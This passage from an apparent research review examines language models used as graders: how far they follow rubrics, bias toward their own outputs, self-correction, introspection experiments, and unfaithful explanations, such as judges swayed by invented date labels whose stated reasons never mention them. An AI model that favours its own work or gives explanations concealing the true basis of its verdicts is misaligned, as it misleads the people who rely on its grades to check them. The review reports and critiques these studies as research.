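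If each judge had ignored the criteria and followed its own taste, we would expect the errors to be more scattered, unless the judges had all learned similar tastes in training. The judges may instead have followed the written criteria, while the human raters also followed unwritten conventions. On the essays, the human raters put 36% of their scores at the top two levels, but Jev and the ordinary judges never put more than about 4% there. Perhaps the raters knew that a very good learner could earn a 5, whereas the judges took the description of that level literally. In that case, a judge's disagreement with the raters would be a sign that it was following its criteria.

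This explanation does not easily account for the Decider's results. The Decider read the same descriptions of the levels, but in one set-up it matched the human score on 51% of the essay judgements, about as often as one rater matched the others. Jev matched the human score on 13% to 15% of them, and the ordinary judges on 14% to 30%. Nobody has explained the difference. The researchers suggest giving the same texts to untrained human readers. If those readers scored the essays as harshly as most of the judges did, the missing conventions would be the likely cause.

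On some panels, agreement with people is also weak evidence of whether a judge used the criteria. Giving every chatbot reply the same marks, without reading them, was right 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three ordinary judges. On the longer answers, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer did about as well as any judge.

Shared errors also limit what a developer can gain by combining judges. The researchers calculated what would happen if Jev kept the verdicts it was confident about and passed the rest to an ordinary judge. This would have saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they used the human scores to choose the confidence cut-off. The errors Jev kept tended to be ones the other judge would also have made.

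### Criteria written by models

Criteria might be easier for a judge to follow if it wrote them itself. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write criteria for conversations, chatbot replies, news summaries and biomedical summaries. The models produced five to eight criteria for each task, such as coherence and relevance, and most of these corresponded to criteria that people had written.

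The models had more trouble applying criteria in specialised subjects, where they could evidently recognise that a summary should be accurate without being able to tell whether it was. When all five models scored conversations using criteria written by Llama, their agreement (intraclass correlation) was between 0.73 and 0.81. For biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 on every criterion written by Llama or GPT-4o. With human criteria, the models' scores for conversations correlated with people's at about 0.8, but the correlations for biomedical summaries ranged from −0.09 to 0.30.

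Siro and colleagues' consistency figures don't support their claim that models interpret their own criteria more effectively than human ones. The researchers scored the same texts with and without examples in the prompt. Averaged over all models and tasks, the two sets of scores agreed with each other about 69% of the time under the models' own criteria and 71% under human criteria.

Criteria for a single question are harder to write than criteria for a whole task. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared criteria written by the model Qwen3-14B with those physicians wrote for HealthBench. In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asked what to do about complications. The physicians' criteria included raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby, and massaging the uterus if she bleeds heavily after the birth. The model's criteria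 were more general, such as giving clear steps for arranging transport.

Half of the model's ten criteria also had the wrong sign. The model had been told to attach negative points to faults, but it attached them to good behaviour. For example, "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" was worth −5. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative points to −17, so an answer that met all ten criteria would score 0. A human marker would probably notice the mistake and award the points anyway, but in this system the judge only decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. This kind of mistake may help explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.04 with the model's criteria and 0.37 with human-written ones.

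When Dhole and Agichtein showed the model the physicians' criteria for 20 similar questions, the correlation between scores from the model's criteria and scores from the physicians' criteria rose from 0.43 to 0.55, though the model also repeated itself more. Much of the improvement therefore came from judgements the physicians had already made.

Dhole and Agichtein also tested how well judges could pick a physician's answer over a bad one. The judges did best with human criteria for the particular question, less well with general criteria, and worst with none. The test was probably easy, because a model had written the bad answers to satisfy criteria for unrelated questions. But it shows that criteria can help when they contain something specific to the question. Because a program calculates the final score from the judge's verdicts on the criteria, the score can't depart from those verdicts,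 as it could on Arena-Hard Auto.

### Looking inside the judge

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, examined how a grade forms inside two small models trained as judges, Themis and Prometheus. They took summaries of news articles and made a second version of each with a few deliberate errors, such as a wrong name, a changed number or a verb in the wrong tense. Then they ran the judge on the faulty version, replaced part of its internal activity with the activity from the clean version, and measured how far the rating recovered:

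effect = (rating after the replacement − faulty rating) / (clean rating − faulty rating)

Suppose the clean summary is rated 4 and the faulty one is rated 2. If replacing the activity at one point in the model raises the faulty summary's rating to 3.5, the effect is 0.75, so that point carries much of the information about the error. If the rating stays at 2, the effect is 0.

Both models have 32 layers, which process the text one after another. The replacement had the most effect at the altered word in the earliest layers, and in the middle layers where the model passes information to the end of the prompt, from which it produces the rating. The rating became readable only around layer 25 or 26. Llama 3 8B, the general model from which developers made Themis, worked in much the same way, so training it as a judge seems to have adjusted an existing process.

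This is good evidence that, when an error lowered the rating, the model was responding to the error itself. It doesn't show how often errors lower the rating, because Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs in which the rating changed. A judge that overlooked most errors could produce the same results on the few it caught.

The experiment also does not show that the judge used its criteria. Wrong names affected the model's internal activity differently from wrong prepositions, and the researchers take this to mean that judges work differently depending on the criterion. But they varied the errors in the summary, not the wording of the criteria, so the difference could come entirely from the errors. A model that had learned to penalize wrong names, whatever its instructions, would show the same difference.

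The same method could test whether a judge relies on its criterion. Researchers could give the judge a summary with perfect grammar and a wrong name, and ask it to rate only the grammar in one run and only the accuracy in another. If the ratings differed, they could copy the judge's internal activity at the words of the criterion from one run into the other. A judge that relied on the criterion should then change its rating, even though the summary was the same.

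## Whether judging draws on introspection

Researchers could also ask a judge why it gave a grade, but its answer is useful only if the model has some access to its own workings. People who say that judging takes introspection may mean that a judge can accurately report why it gave a grade. They may also mean that a judge consults its own reaction to a work, or that a judge grading its own output knows how it produced that output.

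A judge could go by its own reaction to a response, use its knowledge of how it produced the response, or explain its mark truthfully, and it could do any one of these without the other two. Suppose a teacher gives a story a low mark because it bores her, but sincerely tells the pupil that his spelling lowered the mark. She went by her own reaction, but she didn't write the story and her explanation is false. A student marking his own practice paper may deny himself the mark for question 4 because he remembers guessing, then tell his tutor that the answer was wrong. He used his knowledge of how he produced the answer, but he had no particular reaction to it and his explanation is false. A string-matching program can print "no mark: the response doesn't contain 19". That explanation is true, although the program has no reactions and didn't write the response.

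The program's account is true because a programmer wrote the message, and anyone can confirm it by reading the code. Introspection is supposed to be more direct. Philosophers call this privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with hunger. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your behaviour.

### Judging by one's own reaction

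Kant held that someone who calls a poem beautiful is expressing her own pleasure in it. On this view, a judge that feels nothing can't find a poem beautiful, so its score for beauty can only report that readers admire the poem or predict that they will.

One reply is that most developers want a forecast of readers' responses. A picture-book editor can tell which page will make four-year-olds laugh, even if she doesn't find it funny, because she has watched many children being read to. Similarly, a language model has learned from a vast number of reviews and readers' comments. In most studies of AI judges and fiction, a judge that forecast readers' responses perfectly would get a perfect score, whatever it felt.

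Someone who thinks taste needs feeling can answer that forecasts fail on new kinds of work. The editor's experience covers only books like those she has seen children enjoy, but a child can laugh at a new kind of joke. This objection is close to Sibley's worry about the person who relies on rules of thumb. Researchers can test it, though, because it is a prediction about how well judges who rely on forecasts will do. Having feelings doesn't guarantee success either, since a critic with unusual tastes may be a poor guide to what anyone else will like.

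Language models can predict some texts more easily than others, which is slightly like having a reaction to them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that each of five models was less uncertain about the next word when processing its own text than when processing any other model's. But even if predictability influenced the marks of the judge that favoured AI stories, this wouldn't necessarily mean the judge was introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model uses its internal states to classify a text as positive or negative, yet nobody takes this as evidence of introspection.

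### Recognising one's own work

A model usually grades its own output in a new conversation. It has the same weights, and therefore the same tendencies, as when it wrote the text, but no memory of writing it. So it isn't obvious what access it could have to the writing process, beyond recognising the result.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) distinguished between self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own outputs from other texts, and self-preference, its tendency to favour its own outputs. Self-preference is a bias when the quality of those outputs doesn't warrant it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries it had written and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples,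 GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and the better a trained model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes preference, though they acknowledged that the correlation doesn't prove it. Preference may also partly cause apparent recognition. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models and found that they tend to claim as their own whichever text they consider better. When the other text came from a much stronger model, they often did worse than chance. With two texts side by side, a model's success at recognising its own work explained between 61% and 89% of the variation in how often it preferred that work, depending on the type of task. However, training models to recognise their own text also made them prefer it more, which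 supports the idea that recognition causes preference.

Results also depend heavily on the test. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to name which of ten models had written a text, and they were right about 10% of the time, no better than chance.

Even genuine self-recognition would be weak evidence of introspection. You can recognise your handwriting on an old shopping list without remembering writing it, and your family could recognise it too.

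### Telling favouritism from quality

A model that writes the best answers ought to rank its own answers first, so a judge's preference for its own work proves nothing until researchers have allowed for quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this by comparing different judges' views of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

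bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If a judge ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, the judge's bias is 2 places. All eight judges favoured their own answers, with an average bias of 1.22 places. Because every judge assigns the same eight ranks, this implies that judges ranked their own answers at about 3.4 on average, compared with 4.5 if they had all agreed on the ranking.

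The bias persisted when Ansari and colleagues removed the grading criteria, so the criteria didn't create it. But their method can't distinguish favouritism from consistent opinions. A model that wrongly treats a certain drug as the best first treatment will recommend it when writing an answer and approve of it when judging one, so it will rank its own answer too high without recognising the answer as its own.

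In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) considered another explanation, that a judge may be bad at telling good answers from poor ones on questions it finds hard. They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. If the judge rates the replacement nearly as highly, it shows little favouritism towards its own answers. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of being better, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave the replacements. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points, so much of its preference remained.

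When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies, about half the results lost statistical significance. The paper's introduction gives 89.6% as the share of self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty, but the abstract applies that figure to the results that remained significant.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models favour their own work when it contains none of their own prose. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times, and then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. The remaining advantage was 0.003 of a point without two judges that gave almost everything similar scores,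 and 0.18 with them. However, the preference was not significant in a further analysis that let the effect differ between judges.

The researchers then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, and who had really made them made almost no difference. A judge with access to how a selection came about should have been less affected by false labels, so these judges evidently relied on the labels to tell who had made each selection.

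The medical study and the story study conflict less than they appear to. Both compare how different judges score the same item, but the medical judges read whole answers that included their own phrasing and medical opinions, while the story selections contained none of the models' own phrasing. The selections did reflect each model's taste, since a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, but shared taste apparently wasn't enough to produce a bias. Style and shared factual beliefs are therefore the likelier causes of the bias in medicine. This explanation would also fit Lin's finding of no self-preference in the Taiwanese examinations, where an official answer usually settled what was correct.

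Labels had a different effect in the medical study, where naming the model behind each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.094 places. The label "your own" directly identifies the work as the judge's. A model name does so only if the judge can identify itself as that model, and it also carries the model's reputation.

### Correcting one's own errors

If a model had special knowledge of how it reached an answer, it might find its own mistakes more easily than those of others. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models of the time couldn't reliably find their own mistakes. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions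 about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, partly because the wrong options looked plausible on review.

Earlier researchers had reported improvements, but they had used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers. With the key, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The models' main difficulty was therefore judging whether an answer needed changing.

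To compare a model's treatment of its own errors with its treatment of other people's, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message claimed that 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the claim appeared at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. Tsui calculated

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

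Tsui found that 14 models that don't reason at length often failed to correct errors in their own replies, though they corrected the same errors when they came from the user. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. A model would have a blind spot of 65% if it corrected 80 of 100 errors from the user but only 28 of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct these errors but mostly didn't. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, which almost never show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Reasoning models' training examples are full of such corrections.

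Tsui's models hadn't made the planted mistakes, so they had no history to draw on. They were more lenient towards text that appeared to be theirs, much like the judges who believed a label. The effect is smaller for real mistakes. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most of the remaining errors may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, which changing the apparent author can't fix.

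*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether seeing the original conversation helps a model review its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each of which contained five planted errors. It reviewed them either in the conversation where it had written them or in a new one. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, it scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in the new one, not a significant difference. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. The study is small, and Song couldn't verify all the records of Claude's reviews.

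More direct comparisons give mixed results. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) had six models look for errors in reasoning about sound recordings. Four were worse at judging their own reasoning than other models', and two were better. Greater ability doesn't seem to help models judge their own work. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), work by Li found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, because the stronger models' errors are deeper.

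### Testing introspection directly

The strongest early evidence for introspection came from Binder and colleagues in 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it used information missing from the records. But it could have done this by working through each situation and noting what it would do. A judge could likewise predict its own grade by grading the work, without knowing anything about why it gave that grade.

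Song and colleagues (2025), who did not run the review experiment, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model consulted its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they matched another model's, but they didn't. They also proposed a stricter standard for introspection, which requires a model's report about itself to be more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less.

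In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey added a pattern of activity representing a concept to a model's internal states while it was running, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because the change is internal, the model can't detect it just by reading its prompt. Claude models sometimes reported the change correctly and rarely reported one that hadn't happened. Lindsey concluded that they have at least "a limited, functional form of introspective awareness", but said it was unclear how far this applies in more natural conditions.

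Singh and colleagues doubted that such models were specifically noticing changes to their thoughts. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial was either normal or altered, so a model could do just as well by noticing that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's internal states unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B could tell altered trials from normal ones, but they also reported an injected thought when the only interference was in the prompt. When given a separate option for interference through the prompt, Llama did little better than guessing and Qwen tended to report no interference.

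This is a good control, but Singh and colleagues couldn't run it on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They conclude only that existing tests haven't shown introspection, not that models can't do it. They also have a stricter standard than Lindsey did, requiring evidence that a model represents its own states as states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number crossed a threshold. Its report would be reliable, but few people would call that introspection. Lederman and Mahowald raised a related doubt in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), arguing that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept. In October 2026, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* still described privileged access in language models as a matter of debate.

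An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe, comes closest to what a judge would need. They trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different features, then asked the models how much each feature counted. The models reported the weights accurately, and the researchers had designed the experiment so that nobody could guess them from the question. A judge with this ability could tell a developer that it gives correctness twice as much weight as style, but that would describe only its general policy. As Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have stored a fact about themselves during training rather than observed what they were doing at the time.

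### Whether a judge's reasons are the real ones

Researchers can test a judge's explanations without settling what introspection is. They change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, see whether it does, and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the features of the texts that determined the verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of creative texts, 100 of each. One text in each pair carried a label saying it dated from 1950 and the other a label saying 2025. The labels were invented, and the researchers swapped them to see how far the judge's choices moved. If a judge chose the first text 70% of the time when it was "new" and 40% when it was "old", the shift was 30 points. These are the results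 for creative writing:

| Judge | Shift towards the text labelled 2025 | Explanations that mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 points | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% |

An honest judge wouldn't mention the date every time, because in many pairs it made no difference. But with a shift of 71 points, the date must have decided at least 71% of the pairs, so at least that share of Claude 3 Haiku's explanations would have mentioned it if they were honest. On factual questions, Gemma and Qwen did mention the date in 46% and 57% of explanations, more often than their shifts of 37 and 32 points would require, though it still influenced their choices. Perhaps they treated the date as a legitimate reason there, since a recent answer about science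 may well be more accurate.

These judges are old, and the response format put the choice before the reason, so the reason can't have produced the choice. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with the same measures, also found that explanations never mentioned the labels. Putting the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that it produces the answer. In an example from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted the error 3 + 4 = 6 in a model's working. The working carried the error through to a total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18, so the written calculation didn't produce that answer.

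### When a false explanation matters

Most grading needs no introspection. A judge comparing an answer with a key doesn't need to react to the answer or remember writing it, and a judge predicting what readers will enjoy needs to know about readers. Outsiders can measure even a judge's uncertainty, which a developer might use to decide which answers to send to an expert, by having it grade the same answer several times. The exception is a grade that is supposed to express the judge's own response, as Kant thought a critic's verdict does. If models have no such response, they can't give that kind of grade, however well they predict critics' verdicts.

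Explanations also matter because people use them to check grades. An explanation can justify a grade without describing what caused it. Suppose a judge fails a proof because of its untidy layout, but writes that step 4 divides by zero. If step 4 does divide by zero, the proof is wrong and the pupil has a good reason for her mark, although the judge's account of its own decision is false. Similarly, candidates who are legally entitled to reasons for their grade can check those reasons against their script, but not against how the examiner reached the grade.

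A false account does more damage when the stated reason is harder to check. Claude praised a story's clear organisation after invented experts had endorsed it, and a teacher reading that comment would have found it plausible. The grade may still be correct, and a false explanation doesn't change that if somebody has confirmed the grade independently. It does mean that the grade is poor evidence about whether the next one will be correct.

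Suppose a judge always picks the newer of two stories but writes sensible comments about plot. If the newer story is better in 80 of 100 pairs, the judge will be right 80% of the time. On a collection where the newer story is better in only 30 of 100 pairs, its accuracy will drop to 30%, but its comments will sound just as sensible. The developer would have found the problem by swapping the dates on a few pairs before using the judge for anything important, but not by reading more of its comments.
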